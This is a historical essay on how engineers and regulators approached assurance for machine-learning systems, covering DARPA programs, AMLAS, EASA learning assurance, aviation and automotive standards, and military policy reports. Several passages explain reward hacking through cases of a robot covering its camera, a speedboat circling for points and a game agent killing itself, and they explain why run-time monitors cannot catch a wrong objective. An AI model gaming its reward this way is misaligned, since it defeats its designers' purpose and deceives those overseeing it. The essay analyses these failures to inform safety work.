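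Midway through the program, DARPA (2020) wrote that formal safety assurances for such systems still lagged behind the technology. The work advanced verification and run-time monitoring but did not settle how engineers should fit these methods into the rest of the design process. Collins Aerospace, Stanford, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota formed one team. Collins has also given the verification competition three networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, so researchers can test their tools on a realistic aviation problem. *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*, by Karsai at Vanderbilt, described a project to build design tools that would update the assurance argument while a system was running.

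DARPA continued its support after Assured Autonomy through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. That program and the Air Force helped pay for the research behind the 2026 verification competition. The community is small. Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt contributed to Karsai's project, co-wrote the ablation study, and helped organize the competition in both 2025 and 2026. The two technical routes have begun to merge. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to find sets of states that an AI-controlled system provably never leaves. If such proofs can cover larger systems, the network itself could satisfy the barrier condition, and the backup would be a second line of defense. For now the examples are small, and one set of control problems in the 2026 competition had two to six state variables.

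### Little trace of the 2016 agendas

These researchers worked on problems that *Concrete Problems* had listed, but they seldom cited it. Katz and colleagues cited neither *Concrete Problems* nor the FLI priorities. Their motivation came from the needs of aircraft certification and from research on adversarial examples, including the Goodfellow paper with the panda. They thanked a Federal Aviation Administration official for comments and Intel for a grant. Hamilton and colleagues did not cite the agendas either, and based their use of the term "safe exploration" on a 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning. Haugh and colleagues listed neither agenda among their selected references.

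John Launchbury, who ran the DARPA office that later hosted Assured Autonomy, had spoken at the same Pittsburgh workshop as Amodei. In his slides, Neema asked for research on safe reinforcement learning and on detecting shifts in the data, which are close to two of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*. But the sources he named were the RAND report, a study by the Defense Science Board and a 2015 Pentagon strategy for testing autonomous systems. He took his picture of a data shift from a company blog post of January 2014. The two groups had met at the workshop, but that doesn't establish that the program took its ideas from the agenda.

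The revised version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* contains the clearest citation from this side of engineering. Other connections are indirect, through individual researchers. Hamilton and colleagues cited later papers on safe learning by Platzer, who had received an FLI grant, and by Sanjit Seshia, the first author of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*. Both men had worked in formal methods before the agendas appeared, so these citations are better evidence of a shared background than of the agendas' influence.

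### Why a monitor cannot correct a wrong objective

The two problems that Neema's slides share with *Concrete Problems* suit control engineers because both concern a machine that leaves the conditions its designers understood. Reward hacking is different because it concerns the objective itself. According to *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021), run-time assurance separates the task of keeping a system safe from all of the controller's other objectives. This separation makes the monitor simple enough to verify, but it also means the monitor cannot check whether those other objectives are right. For example, a car's braking monitor, even if it worked perfectly, would not detect that the car was taking its passenger to the wrong city.

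A monitor for physical hazards would not stop the cleaning robot from covering its camera, because the robot would not be speeding or hitting anything. Its designers could add a rule against covering the camera, but they would have to think of the trick first, and the robot might then find another, such as turning to face a clean wall. A monitor works best when designers can name the hazard, measure how close it is, and specify a maneuver that avoids it, but they can do none of these when the problem is that the office is not really clean.

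Hamilton and colleagues met a small version of this problem in their pendulum task. The natural scoring method subtracted points for tilting, swinging and using the motor. But an attempt ended as soon as the pendulum tilted too far, so a controller could have lost fewer points by dropping it at once. The team added five points for every step to make staying upright worthwhile. A monitor would have blocked this trick, but only because dropping the pendulum happened to be the hazard it guarded against. The team concluded more broadly that a well-designed reward generally mattered more for training than safe exploration did.

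Proofs about the network have the same limitation. Reluplex can prove that a network meets a requirement, but people have to decide whether the requirement is right. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the ACAS Xu networks violated one requirement, and then decided that the aircraft did not need it.

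## Assuring machine learning in civil aircraft and vehicles, from 2018

A regulator approving a whole aircraft needs more evidence than a proof about a neural network or a monitor that overrides it. From 2018, safety-case specialists at the University of York and certification specialists in the aviation authorities worked on how to combine the evidence when a component learns from data. They kept the structure of their older methods but shifted much of the scrutiny from the code to the data.

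### A survey that found 35 gaps

In 2018 the University of York began the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, partly funded by the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity. Rob Ashmore of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a visiting fellow of the programme, worked with two York computer scientists to survey methods for producing evidence that a trained model is safe enough for its intended use. Their survey, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019), observed that none of the many successful products built on machine learning was safety-critical.

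They divided the life of a model into four stages (managing data, training, verification and deployment) and listed the properties that an assessor should look for in each. The data come first because they serve the purpose that written requirements serve in ordinary software. A data set should be relevant, so images of German road signs would not suit a car for use in Britain. It should be complete, so a set for training a program to recognize animals should show each species against more than one background. It should also be balanced and accurate. Accuracy is difficult because people who label images may disagree, for example, on whether someone walking astride a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

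Ashmore and colleagues distinguished four sets of inputs to judge completeness. The first contains everything the software can accept. For a small grayscale image of 256 by 256 pixels, the number of possible inputs has about 158,000 digits. The other three are much smaller sets within it: inputs the model should expect in normal use, inputs it may get when another part of the system fails, and inputs an enemy might supply. For example, a fly on the camera lens is part of normal use, while a cracked lens is a failure. Engineers can list many of the failures by studying the system's design, but Ashmore and colleagues found no settled way to measure how well a data set covers normal use.

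That was one of 35 open problems on their list. Another was test coverage. Researchers could measure how much of a network a set of tests exercises, but nobody had shown that a higher score made a network safer, so nobody could set a pass mark like the one DO-178C sets for code. A third was an old problem with redundancy. Engineers can train several models and let them vote, but models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

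Neural networks had one advantage over conventional software, which was that their worst-case running time was easier to estimate. Engineers must show that a flight program always finishes its calculation in time, and this is difficult when the amount of work depends on the input. A typical network avoids this difficulty because it does the same arithmetic for every image.

### A pedestrian detector in six stages

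Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson, who co-wrote the survey, then helped write a procedure for engineers, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It provided a safety-case pattern for each of six stages. A pattern is a reusable argument with blanks to fill in. It sets out a claim, the smaller claims that support it, and the type of evidence each one needs. The guidance's recurring example was a network that finds pedestrians at a road crossing.

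| Stage | Claim about the pedestrian detector | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | It meets the safety requirements that the car's designers gave it | Hazard analysis of the car; descriptions of the car and its surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | Its measurable requirements capture what the car needs | Expert reviews and simulations |
| 3. Data | The images are good enough for training and testing | Data requirements, a log of decisions, checks of the images |
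| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained the model suitably | Development log and internal tests |
| 5. Verification | It meets each requirement on images it has never seen | Independent tests, and proofs where possible |
| 6. Deployment | It still meets its safety requirements once installed and in use | Tests of the integrated system, a log of expected errors, monitors |

In the example, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 meters away. This first requirement does not mention machine learning, and it depends on the rest of the car. If a conventional radar also detects pedestrians, the engineers can set a less demanding requirement for the network. AMLAS takes the requirement as given, and the safety case for the whole car must justify it.

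The network draws boxes on an image and does not identify crossings, so in the second stage the engineers translate the requirement into terms they can measure. The sample requirements in AMLAS include placing a pedestrian within five pixels of the true position and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, in any expected light and regardless of the person's pose. Hawkins and colleagues used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to write down, and doubted that anyone could write a complete set of requirements for an open road.

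Like JASON, they warned against judging a model by a single measure. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30. Suppose one model reads 40 as 30 on 2% of signs and as 70 on 0.1%, while another makes each error on 0.5%. The second model is more accurate, at 99% against 97.9%. But if misreading 40 as 70 is 20 times as harmful as misreading it as 30, the first model is safer, with a harm score of 2 + 20 × 0.1 = 4 against 0.5 + 20 × 0.5 = 10.5 for the second.

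For the third stage, the engineers specify the images. These must be taken from where the camera will sit on the car, and must cover sunlight, cloud, headlights on country roads and street lighting. Sometimes a team has to use images that don't fully meet the specification. For example, a public collection of crossing videos shows pedestrians in many poses but few types of crossing, so a team that uses it must explain why that is acceptable. Teams also can't safely collect some images, such as those of a small child running in front of a fast car.

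Checking every combination of conditions quickly becomes impractical. Another example in AMLAS has 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, or 16,856 combinations. By the 3/n rule, showing that the error rate is below 1% for each combination would take 300 images without a mistake, or about five million images in all. Hawkins and colleagues accepted that most practical systems will have gaps in their data, but required engineers to find the gaps and justify leaving them.

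In the fourth stage, the developers train several candidate models, test them and record why they chose one. If the chosen model fails more often in bright sunlight, they usually have to collect more sunny images and train again.

In the fifth stage, people who did not develop the model test it on images the developers have not seen. Developers who saw the images could train the model to handle each failure without fixing the general weakness behind it. The testers look for realistic conditions that make the model fail. AMLAS also allows formal proofs, but Hawkins and colleagues found it hard to translate limits on pixel changes into real conditions such as rain. Tests that add measured amounts of blur, like that caused by dirt on the lens, are easier to relate to driving conditions.

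Finally, the engineers install the detector and prepare for its mistakes. If they trained it only for daylight, a sensor measures the light level and the car returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. That works only if the driver has enough time and attention to take over, which the Patriot crews lacked.

The car can also compare consecutive frames of video and accept the majority result. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames will be right 94% of the time. But errors in consecutive frames are seldom independent. Suppose the detector finds the one pedestrian in ten who wears dark clothes in only 20% of frames, and finds the rest in about 87%. The average is still 80%, but a majority vote now finds only 89% of pedestrians overall and just 6% of those in dark clothes, compared with 20% for a single frame. Voting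 also delays the car's reaction. If five frames take half a second, a car traveling at 20 m/s covers another 10 meters before it reacts.

AMLAS gives engineers a good way to organize evidence, but it leaves some of the hardest claims open. Hawkins and colleagues did not develop the argument that the test equipment represents the real car, or that a mathematical model used in a proof behaves like the real network. The procedure also produces a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for an automatic braking system that detects pedestrians, followed AMLAS and describes it as producing 34 items of safety evidence. The braking system ran only in a simulator. A complete file is useful to a reviewer who reads it critically, but plenty of paperwork did not make the Nimrod's safety case sound.

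### Learning assurance and the W

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approached the same problem from a regulator's perspective. It needed a replacement for the links from requirements to code that DO-178C relies on, and called this replacement "learning assurance." This is planned work to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the model will perform well on new inputs.

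EASA developed the idea with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight software. Their first joint study ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a network that helps a pilot land by analyzing camera images. EASA called the resulting report a "first major step" in defining learning assurance. A second study, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a network that spots other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), an expanded version of the second report, describes both studies.

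Engineers often draw a development process as a V. They work down the left side from requirements to detailed design and code, then up the right side through tests of ever larger parts. EASA and Daedalean turned the V into a W. For the network that spots aircraft, the steps would be:

1. The engineers decide what the whole system must do, and which part of that the network must do.
2. They collect and label images of aircraft, and divide them into separate sets for training, for tuning and for a final test.
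3. Before training, they choose the measures of success, the candidate networks and the computers they will use.
4. They train the candidates and select one.
5. They evaluate the selected network on the test images and study where it fails.
6. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's own computer.
7. They check the converted network's accuracy, speed and use of memory, and integrate it with the rest of the system.
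8. Independent reviewers check that the team used the data correctly throughout.
9. The engineers test whether the whole system meets its original requirements.

Steps 2 to 5 make up most of the first V in the W, and the later steps make up the second. The second V is needed because a network that passed its tests on a developer's powerful computer may behave differently in the aircraft. For example, engineers often round the network's numbers to make it smaller and faster, which can change its outputs. Cima and colleagues devoted much of the second study to keeping the evidence valid through this conversion.

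More than half of the 13 listed contributors worked for Daedalean, which hoped to sell such systems. Working with the company let EASA study a real product, but it also meant that a future applicant helped design the test it would have to pass. The report carried a disclaimer that it created no expectation of approval. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later ran a project with Daedalean on landing guidance. According to Future Transport News' *Daedalean concludes joint FAA project on neural network based runway landing guidance*, the aim was to find out whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the intent of the FAA's existing certification rules.

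### What a bound on future errors can support

Learning assurance depends on generalization, meaning that a model performs about as well on new inputs as on the inputs its developers used. EASA and Daedalean hoped to support this with bounds from statistical learning theory. A simple one applies to a finished network that testers run on n fresh images. With confidence 1 − δ, its true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than

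√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. A network that errs on 1% of the test images could therefore have a true error rate of up to 2.2%.

The bound gets weaker if the developers use the test to choose a network. With 100 candidates fixed in advance, they must replace δ with δ/100 to be 95% confident about all of them, and the margin grows to 1.9 points. If they keep adjusting their networks after seeing the test results, the formula no longer applies. Cima and colleagues similarly warned that evaluating several models on the test images can invalidate the guarantee unless the developers carefully control how they do this.

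The test images must also be independent. An hour of video at 30 frames a second contains 108,000 images, but they may all show one airport in one afternoon's weather. Bounds that use only the training data don't require a separate test but are usually far weaker.

Because such bounds hold only under the test's conditions, Cima and colleagues considered it essential to detect inputs that do not fit the expected distribution. They also wanted engineers to include the rest of the system in the safety assessment. Software that tracks an approaching aircraft from frame to frame can tolerate one missed detection, so engineers cannot calculate the accident rate per flight from the error rate per image alone. They also need to know how often errors occur in consecutive frames, which an average error rate does not show.

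EASA's 2021 guidance for AI that assists people excluded learning in service. It covered only models that developers train before approval and then freeze, so that the network in flight is the one that was tested. AMLAS is slightly more flexible and lets engineers update a model if they then repeat the deployment stage. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program had aimed for assurance that would keep up with a system as it learned. The regulators chose a restriction they could enforce with existing methods, although it meant that improvements would reach aircraft more slowly.

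The FAA's July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance made a similar distinction between "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, and "learning" AI, which changes during use. The agency planned to start with low-risk uses, gain experience, and rely on industry standards where it could. It also advised against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility for an aircraft has to stay with the people who design and operate it.

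### The rules up to December 2026

EASA's guidance had no legal force. In November 2025 the agency took its first step toward binding rules with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the notice was meant to prepare the industry for requirements on AI that assists people or works in a team with them. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems, and expected the proposal to maintain the current level of safety. This first proposal was generic. EASA planned a second to write the framework into the rules for each area of aviation, which Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* said would follow in 2026.

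Meanwhile, EASA continued to revise its guidance, publishing a proposed third issue in 2026 and taking comments until August 12. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, at the time of a demonstration of cockpit, safety and certification systems in Cologne, that by September the agency was moving toward requirements for specific areas.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wanted a stricter rule. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quoted its view that "black box" systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out most large neural networks, although engineers can record a network's inputs and outputs and sometimes explain a single answer. But the pilots have a good point about accidents, because investigators who cannot find out why a system failed may be unable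 to prevent the next failure. Ashmore and colleagues had listed what to record for investigators as an open problem.

Developers had the opposite complaint. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA set objectives but gave no regulatory guidance on the tools and methods for meeting them. It was particularly hard to turn assumptions about where an aircraft will operate into traceable requirements for the network and its data. A flexible rule lets engineers use better methods as they appear, but it can also leave the regulator and the applicant negotiating over what counts as enough evidence. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same problem in the older software rules.

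An industry standard may fill part of this gap. In 2019 SAE International, a US-based engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart in aviation electronics, formed a joint committee of companies, authorities and universities. The committee began with SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), which examines how far existing aerospace standards fit machine learning. In December 2024 it issued a shared vocabulary under the same title that emphasizes supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labeled with the right answer.

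The committee's main product is a process standard that SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The committee opened a draft for comment on August 1, 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Its slides for an FAA meeting that month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. Reinforcement learning was to come later, and EUROCAE listed a separate analysis of what the standard would lack for such systems, with a target date of June 2027.

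Carmakers had to add to their standards for a different reason. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, deals with malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. A detector might miss a pedestrian in a wheelchair because its training images contained nobody in one. It has not malfunctioned in that sense, since it is working as its developers built it. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality," covers harm of this kind, and the SMIRK safety case combined it with AMLAS. UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, calls for a safety case for self-driving vehicles. In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization added ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles. Car engineers now work much as aviation engineers do, making a safety argument for the whole vehicle and providing special evidence for the parts that learn.

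### The five problems when a model has stopped learning

The York and European aviation documents cover the hazards in *Concrete Problems* very unevenly:

| Problem from 2016 | Treatment for a fixed model trained on labeled data |
|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Extensive: data requirements, robustness tests and monitors |
| Side effects | Mostly through the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle |
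| Scalable oversight | As a question of labeling data accurately |
| Reward hacking | Indirect: several measures of performance and hidden test data |
| Safe exploration | Very little, because training takes place before use |

Hawkins and colleagues cited the 2016 agenda *Concrete Problems* once, for the point that a system may meet its acceptance criteria and still behave in unintended ways if engineers rely too much on a single measure. Ashmore and colleagues did not cite the paper. They took the idea of distributional shift from other machine learning research, so their attention to it does not show that *Concrete Problems* influenced them.

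Reward hacking matters less for a pedestrian detector because the detector cannot cover the camera, change a label or choose easier pictures. The cleaning robot covers its camera because its actions affect the images that determine its reward. In supervised training, the detector gives an answer for each image, the computer compares that answer with a label, and the next image arrives whatever the answer was. The detector also stops adjusting itself to improve its score once its developers freeze it.

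A network trained to detect pedestrians can get a good score for the wrong reason. If most pedestrians in the training images stand on striped crossings, the network may learn to look for stripes. This resembles reward hacking, because the score rises without the network gaining the ability the developers wanted. Testers can expose this shortcut with pictures of pedestrians away from crossings and of empty crossings, but they have a harder time testing a robot that might invent a trick nobody has thought of.

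People can also write the wrong objective. Ashmore and colleagues listed training objectives "that do not capture the original intent" among the errors that verification should catch, and recommended an independent review of the requirements. Rewarding a vacuum cleaner for collecting dirt is the same mistake. An independent reviewer can compare a detector's written objective with a fairly clear purpose, but this is much harder when the purpose is a clean office or a helpful answer.

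The need for oversight changes in a similar way. Amodei and colleagues worried about a robot that acts too often for a person to judge each action. Developers of a supervised model collect the right answers in advance, so they need enough accurate labels rather than constant supervision. Those labels can still be expensive. In an eye disease study that Hawkins and colleagues cited, researchers first took labels from a majority vote of three specialists. When the specialists instead settled each disagreement among themselves, the same model's errors fell by 30%.

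These reasons hold only as long as the model is fixed and does not influence its own data. Ashmore and colleagues pointed out that people may change their behavior in response to a model. Pedestrians who learn that self-driving cars always stop may step out in front of them, creating situations that were rare in the training images. If the manufacturer then retrains the detector on recordings from its cars, the old model has helped shape the new one's data. Training and use are then no longer cleanly separated, although the detector still has no incentive to manipulate anyone.

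Reinforcement learning removes the protection, since the program's actions determine both its score and what it sees next. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) noted that AMLAS always bases safety requirements on a model's performance and robustness. But a robot can perform well and robustly on its stated objective by covering its camera, in any light and any room. Hawkins and colleagues focused mainly on labeled data, though they suggested that their advice on requirements and data might also help with reinforcement learning. Focusing on labeled data made sense for engineers who had to assess camera systems in 2021, but it limits how much the documents help with the agents that most worried Amodei and colleagues.

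### Attempts to join the communities

Other researchers started three workshop series to bring together safety engineers and AI safety researchers. The first, WAISE, covered AI safety engineering and met in Sweden in September 2018 alongside SAFECOMP, a conference for safety engineers. Ashmore and a colleague published a method for detecting distributional shift at SAFECOMP that year. SafeAI, the second series, began in January 2019 at the conference of AAAI, the AI researchers' association, and AISafety began that August at IJCAI, another large AI conference.

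Huascar Espinoza, then at the French research institute CEA, helped organize all three. For SafeAI and AISafety, people who studied extreme risks and people who assessed aircraft chose the papers together. Espinoza's fellow organizers for SafeAI included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed Martin. The organizers of AISafety in 2020 included Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, whose talk in Pittsburgh four years earlier had drawn no questions, and John McDermid, a safety engineer at York.

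The workshops mainly produced collections of papers, and WAISE continued at later SAFECOMP conferences. The rules that aircraft builders have to follow came instead from EASA and the standards committees. A committee writing a standard has to leave out an unsolved problem or find a requirement that companies can meet, while researchers can keep discussing the problem at workshops for years.

The Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety aimed instead to map the whole field. In *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, a draft from about 2021 for the Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy, Wang and Englander described the consortium's main project as a "knowledge graph," a linked database covering AI safety and assurance from several points of view. They wrote that the research communities had at first been "only vaguely aware of each others' work" but by then met regularly.

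Wang and Englander meant their own draft to complement the graph with more detail. They cited AMLAS and the York survey for safety engineering, and elsewhere in the same list of challenges they discussed badly specified objectives and machines that might outsmart their designers. They argued that traditional safety engineering was still valuable for organizing the work but needed significant revision for systems that learn. Their outline for the rest of the report was still tentative, and they planned case studies of health care, self-driving cars and smart cities.

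## How defense analysts and policymakers used the idea of AI safety, 2018 to 2021

In June 2018 Google announced that it would stop working on Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing drone video with AI, once its contract ended. Thousands of its employees had objected to the work. Two months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research center that advises the US Navy, each published advice on the risks of military AI. Both warned about accidents, but they meant different things by safety, and only EFF drew on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

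### Two reports in one month

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at EFF, wrote *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018) mainly for defense readers. He suspected that military planners might not rank safety very high, since war is unsafe by nature. He therefore explained that AI researchers used the word to mean the effort to build systems without serious unintended behavior. In a military setting, he wrote, a lack of safety could mean that someone tricks a system into attacking its own side on a huge scale, or that a war starts by accident.

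Eckersley underrated his readers in one respect, because military engineers had practiced system safety for decades. But their standards barely covered programs that pursue the wrong objective, so his warning about these was new. He cited *Concrete Problems* and illustrated reward hacking with two video games. In one, a program steering a speedboat circled to collect bonus points instead of finishing the race. In the other, a program killed its own character to stay on the first level, where it had learned to score more points than on the second. Researchers had only begun to work out how to test for such behavior, and a battlefield, unlike a game, has no settled rules. Eckersley wanted militaries not to use reinforcement learning until there were major breakthroughs.

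Eckersley worried most about many systems reacting to one another, whereas *Concrete Problems* had mostly considered a single robot. Automated trading had contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010. The market recovered, but two countries whose weapons respond automatically to each other might not have the chance to. He thought rival militaries would have to agree on limits while they were still designing the systems, because operating procedures adopted later would not be enough.

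In the meantime, he advised them to use machine learning for logistics, maintenance and defensive cybersecurity, and to keep it out of the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to attacking it. This amounts to eliminating the hazard by design, which is also the Pentagon's preferred remedy. But that is a lot to ask of militaries, since target selection is one of the uses they care about most.

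In the CNA report *AI and Autonomy in War*, Larry Lewis (2018), who had studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan, argued that public debate had focused on the wrong risks. He compared the debate to the oil company BP, whose chief executive made employees put lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later, BP's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded. Lewis likened fears of an AI apocalypse to worrying about spilled coffee, because they concerned general AI, which he considered distant "if it is achievable at all." He cited the same Stanford panel of AI researchers that JASON had relied on the year before.

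Lewis preferred to measure risk by counting what happens in military operations, especially civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces. In Afghanistan, analysts had examined several hundred incidents, identified the main causes for each type of operation, and recommended changes in tactics. They also found that drones were more likely than crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties there, which nobody had recognized before. Lewis wanted militaries to study AI in the same way. He thought an autonomous weapon should be judged by whether it puts civilians at less risk than a soldier would, rather than be required never to mistake a civilian for a combatant, since human soldiers make that mistake too.

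The weak point in Lewis's argument is his division of AI into two kinds. He associated machines that act against people's interests with general AI, and treated narrow AI, which does one specific job, as a tool that might malfunction. The program in Eckersley's speedboat example fits neither category. It could only play one game, yet it defeated its designers' purpose while working exactly as they had built it. Someone who accepts Lewis's division has no reason to look for this kind of failure, known as reward hacking, in the narrow systems a military might buy.

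### The Navy's action plan

A year later, in *AI Safety*, Lewis (2019) applied his approach to the Navy, which had commissioned the work, and set out an "action plan" for it. In both the original and the revised version CNA issued that October, he complained that safety could look like "the forgotten stepchild of ethics." The Pentagon's AI strategy had listed ethics and safety together as one of its four lines of effort. But the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, was writing ethical principles, and the Joint AI Center, the office responsible for getting AI into use, wanted ethicists on its staff. Lewis saw no comparable steps for safety, which he thought needed different experts, with technical and operational knowledge.

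He named three general risks of AI:

- unfairness and bias;
- behavior that people cannot predict or explain;
- hacking and tampering, including tampering with training data.

The Navy could not study these risks by itself. Lewis calculated that the five largest US technology companies spent six times as much on research and development in 2010 as the federal government spent on information technology research, and 15 times as much in 2018. He compared the situation to the early years of nuclear weapons, when most of the expertise was also civilian. He proposed that the Navy work with companies and universities on the general risks and handle the operational ones itself.

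Lewis used bias in American policing and parole as his worked example of a general risk. The choice is odd, since he complains in the same report that ethics is crowding out safety, but the statistics he discussed matter for accidents too. He distinguished several kinds of unfairness and warned that correcting one can make another worse. For instance, a program may wrongly flag the same share of harmless cases in two groups, while a much larger share of its flags are wrong in one group than in the other.

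Suppose a program watches for attacks by small boats in two harbors. In both, it flags 90% of hostile boats and 1% of harmless ones. Each harbor has 10,000 boats, but 100 are hostile in the first and only 10 in the second. The program therefore flags 90 hostile boats and 99 harmless ones in the first harbor, and 9 hostile boats and about 100 harmless ones in the second. About 52% of the alarms are false in the first harbor and 92% in the second. A crew that learned how much to trust the alarms in the first harbor will trust them too much in the second.

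Lewis discussed this kind of misplaced trust at length. In an experiment at Georgia Tech, volunteers saw a guide robot go in circles or in the wrong direction but still followed it when they thought there was an emergency. Troops in Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes made the opposite mistake and chose familiar equipment over better equipment they did not understand. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after misreading correct information from their own systems. Lewis concluded that the Navy should experiment with teams of people and machines well before it relied on them in combat.

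The most useful part of the plan is a list of nine ways to make autonomous weapons less dangerous. Lewis had found that in past attacks on friendly forces, someone in the force usually knew that the target was friendly, but the information did not reach the person who fired. For a system that defends a port, the Navy could place sensors to gain time and have the system warn a boat or disable it before using lethal force. An unmanned vessel can also wait, or move closer for a better look, because it has no crew at risk if the boat turns out to be hostile. If a commander expects an enemy to jam communications, the vessel can be set to return home when it loses contact. All of these measures would help regardless of why the software made a mistake.

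None of them would correct a badly written objective, a problem the plan hardly mentions. Lewis cites a 2013 paper on adversarial examples and quotes a 2014 newspaper article about the risks of AI by Stephen Hawking and three colleagues, including Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Russell and Tegmark later helped write the Future of Life Institute's research priorities, which describe technical problems that Lewis does not take up. Lewis cites neither the priorities nor *Concrete Problems*.

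Of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, the plan comes closest to discussing distributional shift. Lewis noted that a narrow AI program cannot adapt if its task changes even slightly, but he presented this as a limit on what such programs can do and did not discuss the danger that they might fail without anyone noticing. He covered human supervision of weapons in use but not supervision of a program while it learns, and he did not discuss safe exploration at all.

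Lewis came close to the problem of wrong objectives in a passage on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its engineers could not predict its moves and knew only that it would choose whichever move gave it the best chance of winning. Lewis compared this to a commander who orders a unit to take a hill and lets the soldiers decide how. He drew the lesson that AI is unpredictable, but the comparison also suggests that a program, which has only the objective its designers wrote down, lacks what the soldiers understand without being told. They know that they should not destroy the village at the foot of the hill, or report the hill captured when it isn't.

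### Safety under the name of ethics

The Defense Innovation Board approved its principles on October 31, 2019, six weeks after Lewis finished his first version, and the Pentagon adopted a revised set in February 2020. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means a system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. "Governable" means a system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

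An engineer would call both of these safety requirements. Lewis had noted that safety was a major theme in the public's comments to the board, and the board responded to that concern but classified the result under ethics. The ability to shut down a faulty system also appears in the Future of Life Institute's priorities and in MIRI's work on corrigibility. But machines had emergency stop buttons long before either, so the resemblance is poor evidence of influence.

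The principles supported Lewis's complaint in another way, because they included nothing like the hazard grades and approval rules in the Pentagon's system safety standard. In May 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks issued a memorandum to put the principles into practice. It called for a framework for testing AI and monitoring it in use.

Congress had meanwhile created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which published its final report of more than 700 pages in March 2021. Most of it was about how the United States could compete with China and adopt AI faster. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) credited the commission with also devoting a chapter to the risks of autonomous weapons and AI in warfare. The commission concluded that existing military testing was insufficient for AI and that "an entirely new type" would be needed. It recommended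 ways to reach "justified confidence" in AI systems, a phrase from assurance engineering that the White House had also used in its 2016 report.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University made more direct use of ideas from AI safety research. In March 2021 Tim Rudner and Helen Toner began its series of short papers, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Rudner and Toner divided AI safety into robustness, assurance and specification, as researchers at the AI company DeepMind had done in 2018. Specification is the problem of making a system's objective match what people want. It includes reward hacking, which policymakers could now read about in a paper written for them.

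The borrowed vocabulary could mislead engineers. In DeepMind's scheme, "assurance" means monitoring and controlling a system while it runs, whereas safety engineers use the word for justified confidence based on all the evidence, including evidence about robustness and specification.

In CSET's *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, also from 2021, Toner and Zachary Arnold wrote about unintended failures, as Amodei and colleagues had in 2016, rather than deliberate misuse. They expected AI's benefits to outweigh its uncertain risks in the minds of leaders, who might not fully understand those risks and might face competitors willing to move quickly. They thought a few sensitive industries could delay adopting AI for a while, but that it would eventually be used nearly everywhere and its weaknesses would put lives at risk.

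### The people and the money

Jason Matheny's career is the clearest link between the agendas and these policy documents. In 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop in 2016 as director of IARPA. He left IARPA in 2018 and became CSET's founding director in January 2019. He also served on the National Security Commission, as did Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore, who had spoken at the same workshop. He moved to the White House in March 2021 and became president of the RAND Corporation in 2022.

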